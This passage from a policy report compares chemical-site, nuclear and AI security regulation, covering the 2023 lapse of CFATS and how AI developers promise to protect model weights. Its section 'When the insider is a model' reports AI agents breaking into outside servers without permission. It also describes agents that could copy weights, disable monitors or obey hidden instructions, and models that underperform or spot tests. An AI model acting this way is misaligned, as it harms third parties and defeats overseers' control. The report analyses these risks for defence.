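GAO chose the 15 committees partly because their areas had many high-risk sites, so "13 of 15" is not a national rate. Nationwide, there were more than 3,000 committees, but only 14 local accounts could see the names and quantities of chemicals. Some committees may have received the information from state officials, but very few could look it up themselves.

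Secrecy was only partly to blame for the gaps. The 2014 statute required DHS to share what responders needed, as far as DHS thought appropriate. DHS said it had held outreach events with 1,400 committees by the end of fiscal year 2017, and it blamed the gaps on the number of committees and the turnover of their members. Still, officials who have never heard of a protected system will not apply for access to it. DHS promised to contact the committees covering the top 25% of high-risk sites by early 2019, but GAO wanted it to reach all the committees.

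Better access would not necessarily have saved the firefighters at West. The company had already reported its ammonium nitrate to the state. The Chemical Safety Board found that the firefighters lacked training in hazardous materials and that nobody had planned for a fire at the depot.

### Why the AI laws begin with publication

Only people with a reason to read a chemical site's plan could see it, whereas California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish their frameworks. A developer may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. New York and Illinois also require publication.

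No official approves a developer's framework, so publication has to provide some of the oversight that approval provided under CFATS. If the framework were secret, customers, journalists and rival companies could not tell when the developer broke a promise in it.

Peach Bottom offers some support for outside scrutiny. The NRC had approved the plant's security plan, had inspectors on site and received a fairly detailed complaint, which it judged not to be an immediate safety issue. In September a television reporter called to say he had a video but refused to give details. The NRC treated his call as a potentially significant safety issue the same day. Publicity made officials act more urgently. But publishing the security plan would not have exposed the sleeping guards, because the problem was their behaviour, which only someone inside the plant could see.

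Publishing an AI framework has the same limit. Outsiders can hold a developer to a published promise only after an employee, an auditor or a theft reveals that the developer has broken it.

The case against publishing details is also strong. Disclosing that two people must approve every transfer of weights does little harm, but naming them would let a spy know whom to bribe. Publishing a list of machines that still lack the latest software update would be worse. But the developer makes the redactions, and SB 53 does not require an official to agree to them. A company can therefore remove an embarrassing passage along with the dangerous ones, and readers see only its explanation.

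Secret plans carry a risk of their own if a regulator stores them all in one place. Suppose 3,000 sites each keep their own plan, and each plan has a 1% chance of theft in a given year. On average, thieves take 30 plans a year. If the regulator now keeps a second copy of every plan in one system, which also has a 1% chance of a complete breach, that adds

0.01 × 3,000 = 30

thefts a year on average. But these thefts do not come in thirties. In 99 years out of 100 the central store loses nothing, and in the other year it loses all 3,000 plans, so the thief can search them for the weakest site. The figures are invented, and a government system might be much harder to enter than a small warehouse's office computer. It would also attract more capable thieves.

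A central store of AI security plans would hold only a few documents, because there are few large developers. But each plan would interest foreign intelligence services, and a state attorney general's office is unlikely to protect its files as well as a leading developer can.

### Between secrecy and publication

Lawmakers have options between publishing a whole plan and hiding all of it. The table compares four arrangements, which they could also combine.

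| Arrangement | What outsiders learn | What a break-in at the regulator could expose | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary, with the full plan open to inspectors on site | The main promises | Inspectors' notes | Officials cannot easily compare plans or recheck a detail |
| Public summary, with the full plan held by the regulator | The main promises | Every plan | Safety depends on the regulator's own defences |
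| Published plan with the firm's redactions | Whatever the firm leaves in | Little that is not already public | The firm decides what to hide |
| Separate file on hazards for emergency responders | Responders learn what is on site | Names and quantities of chemicals, but not the defences | Responders have to know that the file exists |

Reading the full plan on site suits AI better than it suited CFATS. DHS had thousands of plans to review and could not have sent staff to study each one from the beginning, whereas a few inspectors could visit every large AI developer. Illinois already lets developers require auditors to read sensitive material on the premises without copying it. But inspectors who cannot take anything away will find it harder to seek a second opinion or notice that two developers share a weakness. They could keep short notes on each weakness and store them under a code instead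 of the company's name.

The West case shows the risk of keeping too little information in one place, because officials could find missing sites only by comparing central lists. A regulator needs to know which companies the law covers, but it does not need a permanent copy of each company's security plan.

The public summary has to include claims that readers can check. It could name the class of attacker that the defences should stop, give the date of the last test by an outside team, and state how many promised measures are overdue. None of this tells a thief how to get in, though a large number of overdue measures might encourage thieves to look for a way. An independent assessor could read the full plan and confirm that the summary is fair and that security requires the redactions.

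A regulator that does take full copies also needs a date for deleting them. CISA still held its copies of the security plans six months after it lost the power to enforce the plans. Deleting the copies sooner would have protected the sites, but if Congress had revived the programme, CISA would have had to collect them all again.

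## What the 2023 expiry of the chemical rules shows

Before CFATS expired, Congress renewed it four times, often late and for short periods. The first authorisation, in 2006, lasted three years, according to Johnson's *Overcoming a stalemate*. The 2014 statute added four years. The Washington Times (2019) describes a last-minute Senate deal that added 15 months, and Security Magazine's *US Senate passes bill to extend CFATS* (2020) reports another three-year extension.

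In July 2023 Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, wanted to extend the chemical rules for five years. The House passed a two-year extension by 409 votes to 1, two days before the rules were due to expire. Representative Pallone complained that Congress had "come down to the wire again". On 26 July Peters asked the Senate to pass the House bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects.

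Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, first offered a trade. According to the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023), he would let CFATS continue if the Senate attached his Duplication Scoring Act, which would have officials check every new bill for overlap with existing programmes. Peters refused, saying that several committees had concerns about Paul's bill and that it was unrelated to chemicals. Paul then objected, and CFATS expired on 28 July. He could block the faster procedure but not an ordinary vote, which would have taken more of the Senate's time. The Senate never passed the bill.

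### What stopped

After the rules expired, sites no longer had to report their chemicals or keep to their approved security plans, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). CISA could no longer inspect them, enforce the rules or check names against the terrorist watchlist. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reports that roughly 100 inspectors kept their jobs but moved to a voluntary programme. That programme, ChemLock, gave free advice, site assessments and exercises to any chemical firm that asked.

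Four months after the rules expired, Murray (2023), a CISA official, estimated in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that at least 200 more sites had acquired dangerous chemicals and that employers had made access decisions about some 36,000 people without CISA's vetting. These are the agency's own estimates, published while it was urging Congress to renew the programme. The second is a projection that multiplies the about 9,000 names CISA had been vetting each month by four. A nearly identical text, HS Today's *CFATS Expiration*, gives 180 sites for the same four months and 41,000 people since the end of July. The higher number of people may reflect a later date, but the two figures for sites suggest that CISA's estimates were very rough.

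Murray also wrote that CISA would probably have identified a known or suspected terrorist during those four months. The department has since said that it vetted about 500,000 people under CFATS and found 13 on the watchlist. At that rate, the expected number of matches among 36,000 people is

36,000 × 13 ÷ 500,000 ≈ 0.94,

which gives about a 61% chance of at least one. Spreading the 13 matches evenly over the seven and a half years of vetting gives a chance of about 44%. The claim is plausible, but the odds were not far from a coin toss. A match also means only that someone was on the list, not that he was planning an attack.

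In another respect, 36,000 is too low, because CISA had also been continuously rechecking everyone in its vetting system, about 500,000 people when the programme ended. If one of them was added to the watchlist in 2024, their employer would not have found out through CISA.

Murray estimated that hundreds of security gaps had gone unnoticed, based on CISA's record while the mandate was in force, when it made 160 inspections a month and found gaps in more than a third of them. That record is good evidence that inspections found problems, but weaker evidence that security got worse when they stopped.

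### The position in late 2026

CFATS has not returned. In January 2024 the head of the chemical distributors' association still considered Paul the main obstacle to a separate renewal bill, according to ICIS's *No end in sight for lapse of US chemical anti-terrorism program* (2024). Supporters also tried, without success, to revive the programme through larger bills. The House Rules Committee published an amendment from Representative Andrew Garbarino that would have set aside $70 million to run it, and 3E, a compliance information company, describes Representative Laurel Lee's attempt to restore it through the annual defence bill.

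In September 2024, more than a year after the programme expired, CISA still had 214 people working on chemical security and had filled 96% of the posts, according to GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026). A year later it had 52. Most of the loss therefore came with the federal staff cuts of 2025, though the expiry made these posts easier to cut. In its budget proposal for 2026, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *Reader Comment* (2026), the department cited the expiry as a reason to remove 178 posts and $40 million, and also proposed eliminating ChemLock.

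ChemLock survived in a much smaller form. CISA still offers training and guidance but has stopped most on-site assessments, and inspectors no longer help individual sites. Companies told GAO that they did not know whom to call with security questions. One recalled that when an illegal campfire spread to its fence, its former contact had brought together police, firefighters and a railway company.

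GAO recommended that CISA find a way for chemical firms to voluntarily have staff checked against the terrorist watchlist. The Department of Homeland Security refused, citing legal, privacy and resource problems, and said ChemLock and its other help were enough. This is a weak answer, because ChemLock does not include watchlist checks and CISA had already cut most of its services.

### An experiment without measurements

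The expiry looks like a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes the rules for one group but not for another. A researcher would compare the change at former CFATS sites after July 2023 with the change over the same period at similar sites whose rules stayed the same. Chemical sites at ports might serve as the comparison group, since Congress had exempted from CFATS those that the Coast Guard already regulated.

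Suppose the share of former CFATS sites with a monitored alarm fell from 90% to 78%, while the share of port sites fell from 92% to 89%. The estimated effect of the expiry would be

(78 − 90) − (89 − 92) = −9 percentage points.

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups, such as a rise in the cost of guards. These percentages are invented, because CISA could no longer collect real ones after the programme ended. In June 2026 officials told GAO that the agency had not assessed the effects of the expiry.

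The data from before the expiry are also a problem for the comparison. GAO asked for the old CFATS records, but CISA no longer kept them in a form that GAO's auditors could readily review, and GAO judged the data too unreliable to use. CISA drafted a new assessment of risks to the chemical industry in February 2025 but has not issued it, and its last completed one dates from 2015.

In 2024, while it still had inspectors, CISA could have asked a random sample of former CFATS sites to accept a voluntary visit and compared the findings with each site's last inspection report. The sites that agreed would probably have been the better-run ones, so the visits would have understated any decline in security. A large decline among them would still have been informative.

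The best available guide to what sites did is the cost of keeping each measure. The Congressional Research Service expected that owners might leave barriers, lights and detection equipment in place but stop paying people to monitor them. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, the expiry reduced the penalty for not carrying out the plan, *P*₂, to zero. An owner who had already built a fence would save little by removing it, but could save money every month by cancelling an alarm contract. The ammonium nitrate distributor from the earlier example would probably keep its cage but might stop escorting visiting drivers, which would make the warehouse easier to rob without changing how it looks.

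That is a prediction. GAO interviewed six chemical companies and does not report how many sites dropped a security measure. It chose the companies partly because they were willing to talk or because CISA had recommended them, and it warns that their views do not represent the industry.

Even a good survey would be hard to interpret because of timing. Chemistry World's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards’ expiry means rules will not be enforced* reported that security experts expected Congress to renew the rules in autumn 2023, so many firms had reason to wait in the first months before cutting security. From 2025, firms also lost much of CISA's voluntary help. A decline in security measured in 2026 would therefore combine the effects of losing the mandate and losing that help.

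GAO does not mention any terrorist attack with chemicals from a former CFATS site since the expiry, but such a short period without one is weak evidence that the expiry did not raise the risk. If the expiry doubled the rate of such attacks from one every 20 years to one every 10, the chance of three years without one would fall only from about 86% to 74%. An attack would not prove that the expiry raised the risk either, because even at the old rate there would be about a 14% chance of at least one in three years.

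### Paul's objections and the replies

Paul said he favoured security standards but doubted that government had to impose them. He argued that the owner of a $100 million plant has to insure it, and the insurer will insist on a fence. He guessed that nearly every plant would keep its fences and barbed wire without CFATS, because owners want to protect their investment.

This argument is reasonable for damage to the plant itself, but much weaker when most of the harm falls on other people. CISA's *Can we Afford the Risk* (2023) counts more than 7,000 schools, colleges and universities and more than 300 hospitals within a mile of a high-risk site. An owner might have to compensate neighbours after a release, but it cannot pay more than its assets and insurance cover.

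The argument is weakest for theft, the main concern under CFATS. If someone steals a few sacks of fertiliser from a distributor and builds a bomb, the distributor's direct loss is the price of the fertiliser. Its insurer has little reason to demand better locks unless a court might hold the distributor liable for the bombing.

Owners also cannot vet staff against the terrorist watchlist, however strong their incentives, because only the government can give access to it. CISA officials and every company and industry group that GAO interviewed called the end of this vetting the most serious loss. But the government could offer vetting without requiring security plans, as GAO has proposed, so this is a better argument for vetting than for the whole programme.

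Paul also objected, citing GAO, that CFATS duplicated other programmes. GAO's *Chemical Security* (2021) compared CFATS with eight other federal programmes and found some duplication in six of them. At least 550 of about 3,300 CFATS sites were also subject to other programmes. That leaves as many as 2,750 sites, or five in six, for which GAO found no overlap. The true overlap may be larger, because GAO had to match sites by name and address across separate lists.

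Even the overlapping sites did not necessarily have to do everything twice. CFATS let them submit information prepared for other programmes, although its guidance did not specify what they could reuse. GAO also counted rules as similar if they had comparable effects, even when their purposes differed. It recommended that the agencies identify the shared sites and clarify the guidance. Those changes would have addressed much of Paul's complaint without ending the programme.

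GAO found gaps as well as overlaps. The CFATS statute excluded more than 1,600 water and wastewater sites, and the other programmes that covered them had no equivalent to four of the 18 CFATS standards. The same report could therefore support extending the rules to more sites.

Paul's third objection was that the rules protected large companies from competition. A big firm can spread the cost of a compliance officer over many sites, while a small firm might not be able to afford one. This also gave him an answer to Peters, who had listed Dow, BASF and several trade associations as supporters of renewal. If regulation keeps out small rivals, support from large companies is not evidence that the regulation serves the public.

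Besides manufacturers of that size, the supporters included associations of chemical distributors and farm retailers. Some of them may have wanted the services more than the rules. The American Chemistry Council's *Congress Must Act*, for example, emphasises watchlist vetting and help with identifying cyber threats. Industry support is good evidence that the established firms could tolerate the cost, but it provides little evidence about whether the plans would stop a thief.

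Paul's stronger complaint was that the Senate's homeland security committee had held no hearing on whether CFATS worked since the programme was last renewed. Peters, who led the committee, did not dispute this in his reply. CISA said the programme's effectiveness was "not up for debate" and cited the 409–1 vote, which showed political support rather than effectiveness. It also claimed that CFATS had improved security by an average of nearly 60%, but that figure does not measure how much harder sites became to rob. Still, Paul's trade would have renewed CFATS without a hearing, in return for a rule about future bills.

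### What the programme cost

According to GAO, the department estimated in 2007 that CFATS would cost $8.5 billion between 2006 and 2015, assuming it covered 5,000 sites. The department had little besides expert judgment to base the estimate on, because Congress had given it six months to write the rules.

The department later compared the forecast with ten years of records. CISA's *Retrospective Analysis of the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2020) put the ten-year cost to chemical sites at $1.68 billion, 83% below the forecast of $9.84 billion. The forecast had overestimated both the number of sites and the cost of their security measures. The full study, CISA's *Retrospective Analysis of the 2007 Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2020), gives its totals in 2017 dollars. Chemical Facility Security News (2020) praised the analysis but listed costs it had left out,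 so the true figure may be higher.

Both totals are present values, which count later costs for less, in this case by 7% a year. Dividing by ten would therefore understate the yearly cost. The level annual payment with the same present value is

$1.68 billion × 0.07 ÷ (1 − 1.07⁻¹⁰) ≈ $240 million.

The government's own spending adds to this. Garbarino's amendment would have provided $70 million to run the programme, which brings the total to roughly $310 million a year. The $70 million is close to the programme's earlier annual average. Insurance Journal (2014) described CFATS as a $595 million programme, or about $85 million a year if that figure covers the seven years from 2007.

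A break-even calculation divides this cost by the loss from one attack. The result is the number of attacks the programme would have to prevent each year to pay for itself. For a loss of $10 billion, it is

$310 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.031 attacks a year,

or one every 32 years.

| Loss from one attack | Attacks CFATS would have to prevent |
|---|---|
| $1.7 billion | One every 5 or 6 years |
| $10 billion | One every 32 years |
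| $100 billion | One every 320 years |

The loss in the first row is roughly that of the Oklahoma City bombing, counting only its 168 deaths at $10 million each, which is close to the values US agencies use. If CFATS prevented only attacks of that size, it would have had to stop about two a decade to justify its cost. That seems like a lot, given how rare such bombings have been in the United States. The programme is much easier to defend if it reduced the risk of a disaster costing tens of billions of dollars.

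The table counts only prevented attacks. If a $10 billion attack would happen once every 16 years without the rules, CFATS would have to prevent half of them to break even. The audits and scores do not show whether it prevented half, a tenth or none. But anyone who thinks the programme was worth its cost has to believe that the danger and the programme's effectiveness were together great enough to reach the threshold. The 2007 forecast would have set a much higher threshold, about one $10 billion attack prevented every seven years.

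Vetting would have to prevent far fewer attacks to justify its cost. CISA spent about $500,000 a year on it, according to GAO, or roughly $300,000 for each of the 13 matches. Preventing one $10 billion attack in 20,000 years would cover that spending. Even if the expense to firms and the loss of privacy for employees were valued at 20 times the government's spending, preventing one such attack in about 950 years would be enough. Cost therefore seems a poor reason for the department not to offer vetting again.

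The figures give Paul's point about small firms some support. Divided among about 3,300 high-risk sites, the $240 million averages at most about $73,000 a site each year, because sites that only filed a Top-Screen spent some of the money. That amount would matter far more to a distributor with 30 employees than to a large manufacturer. Low-tier sites probably paid less than the average, since their security requirements were lower.

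### Expiry dates and security investment

Murray argued that a stable programme let firms plan their security budgets years ahead, which is why CISA preferred long authorisations. Suppose a stronger storage building costs $50,000, and a site without one expects to lose $15,000 a year in penalties and repeat inspections for as long as the rules last. The building is worth buying under a five-year authorisation, when it saves the owner $75,000, but not under a two-year one, when it saves $30,000, less than its price.

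The owner might still buy it if renewal looked likely. If *q* is the owner's estimate of the chance of another two years, the purchase pays when

$30,000 + *q* × $30,000 > $50,000,

which requires *q* to be more than two-thirds. After four renewals, many owners could reasonably have been that confident, so short authorisations may have done little damage while the pattern held. After 2023, they would have less reason for confidence. If Congress now revived CFATS for two years, firms would probably invest less than they did under the same law in 2020.

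Uncertainty about whether the rules will last also affects what firms buy. It gives an owner reason to hire a guard by the month instead of building a wall, because he can end the guard's contract if the rules expire. The measures that suit a short authorisation are therefore the most likely to disappear when it ends.

An expiry date is supposed to make legislators check whether a programme works. With CFATS, the deadline passed without the hearing that Paul wanted, and the expiry then cut off the information needed for a proper evaluation. A legislature could instead require an independent evaluation by a fixed date and keep the duties in force until it votes to change them. If it chooses an expiry date, it should fund the regulator to preserve its inspection records and revisit a sample of sites after the programme expires.

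## What is known about AI developers, and how far the older cases apply

AI developers publish a good deal about how they plan to protect model weights but very little about how well the protection works. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, could not assess what companies spend on securing weights because they so rarely disclose it (*AI Safety Index*, 2026). Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own safety frameworks and from outsiders who have scored the text of those frameworks.

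### What the largest developers promise

Google DeepMind's framework, as of June 2026, uses RAND's security levels. It recommends SL2+ for a model that could seriously help someone make weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, SL3 for one that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate that research. Google recommends more security for the research models because a thief could use one to build still more powerful models, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). But SL3 is the level meant to stop criminal groups, so Google could follow its own advice on a model that helps with weapons and still lose it to criminals. These are also only recommendations, so an attorney general would find it hard to show that Google had broken a promise.

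Anthropic commits to keep or improve its existing ASL-3 protections for models that could help someone make known types of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. For models that could help with new types, it promises measures at least as strong. The document containing these commitments also recommends a stricter test for the whole industry, under which developers should make a strong argument that neither use of their models nor theft of the weights will make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic's promises for itself are less ambitious.

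OpenAI's framework requires security controls once a model reaches the level the company calls High capability. Both OpenAI and Anthropic may take competitors into account. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in light of the risk from other companies' models, provided it says so publicly, does not increase the overall risk of severe harm and keeps its safeguards more protective than theirs. Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by comparing its safeguards with its rivals', but its board and a separate oversight trust must approve if the comparison plays a major role.

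This reasoning is partly right about theft, because a thief gains little from stealing a well-guarded model if a careless rival has one that is just as good. But if every developer reasons this way, the most careless one sets the standard for all. CFATS required each chemical site to meet the security level for its tier, regardless of what other sites did.

DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had not published a framework by June 2026. All four release the weights of at least some of their models publicly, so nobody needs to steal those weights.

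### How outsiders scored the promises

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 25% on one it partly addressed, and 100% on one it met to the highest possible standard. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency. Total scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A framework that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

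The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies in six areas, using public information and a survey that five of the companies answered. The best overall grade was Anthropic's C+. The overall grade is a poor guide to the security of model weights, because it also reflects things like whether a company answered the survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The separate grade for safety frameworks is more relevant.

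| Developer | Commitment on weight security | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute | Total score, Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3 protections or stronger for models that could help make weapons of mass destruction | B− | 34% |
| OpenAI | Security controls and independent security audits at High capability | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | SL2+, SL3 or SL4, depending on what the model can do | C | 20% |
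| Meta | At the highest risk level, access for only a small number of experts (2025 framework) | C− | 21% |
| xAI | "Appropriate information security standards", without detail | D | 16% |

The two sets of results broadly agree, but the institute's experts used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than independent results would be. Stelling and colleagues also scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since rewritten.

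Their scores for security measures alone ranged from 0% to 74%. Amazon scored highest because it spent nearly three pages on its security and named its encryption standards. Microsoft scored 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40%, Meta 10% and xAI 0%. Meta scored much higher than OpenAI, 75% to 10%, on whether the framework states how secure the weights have to be. OpenAI had listed measures without saying what they must achieve, while Meta had mostly said what its security must achieve and listed few measures.

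G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, scored 90% on the second criterion. It wrote that even state-sponsored groups should be highly unlikely to obtain its weights. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer with an internet-connected model could yet promise this against the most capable states, so G42 may have scored highly for promising security it cannot provide. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework.

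Scores were much lower for evidence that the measures would work. Amazon received 50% for checking some of its measures with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about how a system behaves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received 25% each, and the other eight companies received 10% or less.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they graded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a collection of quotations from the same 12 companies' policies, shows that the presence of a commitment can mean little. It lists provisions on accountability for all 12, yet the median score for governance was 20%. A company with strong security and a short document would also score below one with weak security and a long document. DHS's scores for chemical sites had a similar fault, but DHS could send inspectors to check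 whether security measures such as cameras were in place.

### Tests by outsiders

Outside testers examine many frontier models before release, mostly to find out what a model can do or whether users can get around its refusals. The Future of Life Institute's three indicators of external testing all cover this kind of testing. Good results on these tests are no evidence about whether someone could copy the model's weights.

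Some developers may have paid for break-in tests and kept the results private, which would be sensible until the weaknesses were fixed. The frameworks contain little about how rigorous such tests would be. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI's framework calls for independent security audits of models with High capability but gives no detail for its top level, Critical. The Anthropic policy they scored mentioned planned audits but did not require them.

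There is also no agreed standard for a demanding security test. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked writing such a standard as the second most cost-effective task in AI security. Some of the paper's authors sell these tests. Without a standard, two developers could both say they had passed, even if one had faced three testers for two weeks and the other thirty testers for six months.

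### What the absence of a known theft is worth

The *International AI Safety Report* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. It presumably does not count as theft the leaks of Meta and Mistral models that RAND cited.

How reassuring this is depends on how many thefts would become public. Suppose that eight developers each have a 10% chance of losing their weights in a given year, and that one theft in five becomes known. The chance of seeing no public case in three years is

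(1 − 0.1 × 0.2)²⁴ ≈ 62%,

even though thieves would have succeeded 2.4 times on average. If the yearly chance of theft were only 1%, the chance of a clean public record would be 95%. A clean record is therefore about one and a half times as likely with the better security as with the worse, which is very weak evidence for a tenfold difference in risk. The inputs are guesses, but no plausible choice turns three quiet years into strong evidence.

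California's law does little to raise the share of thefts that become known, because it requires a report only when a theft leads to harm (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The state is also setting up a way for the public to report incidents, but the public is unlikely to notice a theft that the developer missed.

Enforcement has a similar problem. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. These work best for promises that anyone can check, and outsiders cannot see whether a developer's access controls are missing. They could see, before the law took effect, that xAI had released Grok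 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's test results, although the company had promised in its framework to share such results.

The remaining source of information is employees. At Peach Bottom, employees exposed the sleeping guards after official checks had failed. A regulator that depends on such tips has good reason to care about AI companies' non-disparagement agreements and whistleblowing policies. The Future of Life Institute criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and urges several other companies to publish a whistleblowing policy.

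### When the insider is a model

In 2026, several developers' own AI agents (models that carry out tasks by running software) accessed outside systems without permission. In one case, OpenAI's agents hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

An AI agent that writes code or runs experiments for its developer has passwords and permissions that no outsider has. If it uses them in ways nobody authorised, it poses the same problem as a human insider. It might copy out model weights, disable a monitor that is slowing its task, or follow instructions that a thief has hidden in a document. A security plan that covers only staff and outsiders would miss this threat. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked permission rules for AI agents as the third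 most important task, and the study of AI systems attacking the machines they run on as the fifth most cost-effective.

The NRC's insider rules carry over in part to AI models. Criminal record and credit checks are useless for a model, but it still makes sense to watch for unusual behaviour, limit access to what a task needs and require a second approval, provided the second approver is not another copy of the same model. Every copy shares the same faults, so a flaw that makes one copy misuse its access could affect thousands at once, whereas a corrupt guard is usually an exception among his colleagues.

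Because copies of a model share the same faults, testing is also more informative for models than for people. A developer can put a model through thousands of staged temptations before giving it any real access, and the results apply to all the copies. But a capable model might behave well because it detects the test. Stelling and colleagues list deliberate underperformance and evasion of restrictions among the ways advanced models could undermine risk management.

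Hugging Face's response to the attack on it supports the nuclear lesson about rehearsal. The company's investigators tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company switched to open-weight models. A written response plan could easily have listed the closed models as tools. A rehearsal would probably have shown, before a real attack, that their safeguards would block the work.

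### Copies that leave without a trace

A thief can copy model weights over a network, so much of what chemical inspectors checked, such as fences, gates and stock, matters less for AI developers. Armed break-ins and theft of machines are still possible.

The nuclear condition for a successful defence, that detection and response together take less time than the attack, carries over well. A thief copying one terabyte over a connection of one gigabit per second needs

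8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds,

or a little over two hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to a hundredth of that speed, the thief needs more than nine days. The limit does the job of a thicker wall, and an auditor can measure it. It is also less of a burden than it sounds, because the text that a model sends to customers takes up very little space.

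The delay helps only if someone is watching, as with a wall, and a patient thief could send the file in small pieces that look like ordinary traffic. The theft rules for plutonium assume that guards can still catch thieves at the fence or pursue them beyond it. Guards can't pursue stolen weights, so the case for testing detection is stronger for AI developers than it was for nuclear sites.

### Thieves who work for states

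CFATS addressed terrorism, and the NRC's design basis threat largely leaves out foreign states, so neither record can show that a mandated plan stops an intelligence service. But the NRC's practice of defining the attacker for companies is more attractive for AI, because a developer knows even less about foreign spies than a reactor operator knows about terrorists.

A government-defined threat helps only if companies can afford to defend against it. Suppose that reaching SL4 costs $200 million a year whatever the size of the company. That is 0.4% of revenue for a developer with $50 billion, but nearly 40% for one with just over $500 million, the point at which the state laws begin to require a framework. The government could set the required security level by what the model can do, as Google DeepMind's framework does, but a small company with a dangerous model could not afford that level.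 It would have to rent space in someone else's secure facility, obtain public money or not build the model.

A regulator that is reluctant to force that choice can avoid it by describing a weaker attacker. GAO suspected that the NRC had done something like this when, after industry objections, it revised the threat that nuclear plants must defend against. This could happen more easily with AI, because the largest developers may be able to afford a level of security that their smaller competitors cannot, and both will lobby.

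Companies also need intelligence about the attacker. An engineer told to withstand "a leading state agency" needs to know which suppliers the agency has compromised, how it recruits staff and what it does once it is inside a network. The NRC gives its licensees details about the threat that it withholds from the public. Gekker and colleagues recommend that the US government share classified threat intelligence with AI laboratories and adapt its vetting for people with access to sensitive AI capabilities. Both would take time, and officials may be willing to show the material to only a few people at a company that employs researchers from many countries. If neither the money nor the intelligence is available, requiring companies to defend against a government-defined threat would mostly lead them to write documents claiming a level of protection that none of them has reached.

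### A short queue and few reviewers

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies. It also claims that the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is several orders of magnitude above existing training runs, so no current model reaches it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington research institute, reports outside estimates that a few models had already passed it, including some from OpenAI and xAI. Carnegie is much more likely to be right, because Belfield's (2024) *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* puts GPT-4, a model from 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, already a fifth of the threshold. Since research institutes disagree this much about who is covered, a small regulator will need the companies' own records, just as DHS needed chemical sites to complete their Top-Screens honestly.

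The numbers are still tiny beside the 3,120 plans that DHS had waiting in 2013, so the chemical backlog looks like a poor guide. Skilled reviewers could bring it back. Suppose that a proper review of one developer takes four specialists three months, or 12 months of specialist time. Reviewing eight developers once takes

8 × 12 = 96 specialist-months.

Eight full-time specialists could do that in a year. If the agency can hire only two, it needs four years, by which time the first plans would describe systems that no longer exist. DHS could speed up by training more inspectors to check fences and locks, but there is no comparable supply of people who understand both frontier AI systems and foreign espionage.

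With so few firms, the same team could also review every developer, notice when one had solved a problem that another still had, and stage a simulated attack on each. But publishing totals for six or eight companies may reveal which one failed, so the regulator may publish less.

Sanctions are harder to predict. Officials might hesitate to suspend a leading AI model because doing so would disrupt a great many customers, whereas closing one warehouse harms few people besides its owner. Yet the Future of Life Institute reports that the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026, citing national security under export-control rules. That order makes a threat to stop a large developer's product more believable than the fines in the state laws, although it was not about poorly secured model weights.

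### Plans that age in months

AI companies' documents have a shorter useful life than a nuclear licensee's plan, which the licensee can write around a building that will stand for decades. Anthropic's policy went from version 2.2 in May 2025 to version 3.2 in April 2026. OpenAI's framework was still the April 2025 version when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence in June 2026. A company may weaken a promise when it revises its document, but if it leaves the document unchanged, the text may no longer fit the systems it describes.

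This weakens the case for copying DHS's approval of whole plans and strengthens the case for the NRC's rule on changes, under which a licensee needs permission only for changes that make the plan less effective. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell a reasonable adaptation from a retreat. The NRC's test requires that same judgment. An AI regulator would have to make it far more often, and would again need people qualified to do so.

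Attackers' tools are changing as well. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for less than $50 a run in the cheapest cases. At $50 a run, the $10,000 that RAND allowed a lone professional hacker would pay for 200 runs. Companies restrict access to such models, and defenders can use them to find flaws first, so it is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. But a security level that RAND described in 2024 by an attacker's budget may already require stronger defences than it did then, and a regulator will notice this only if it revises the description regularly.

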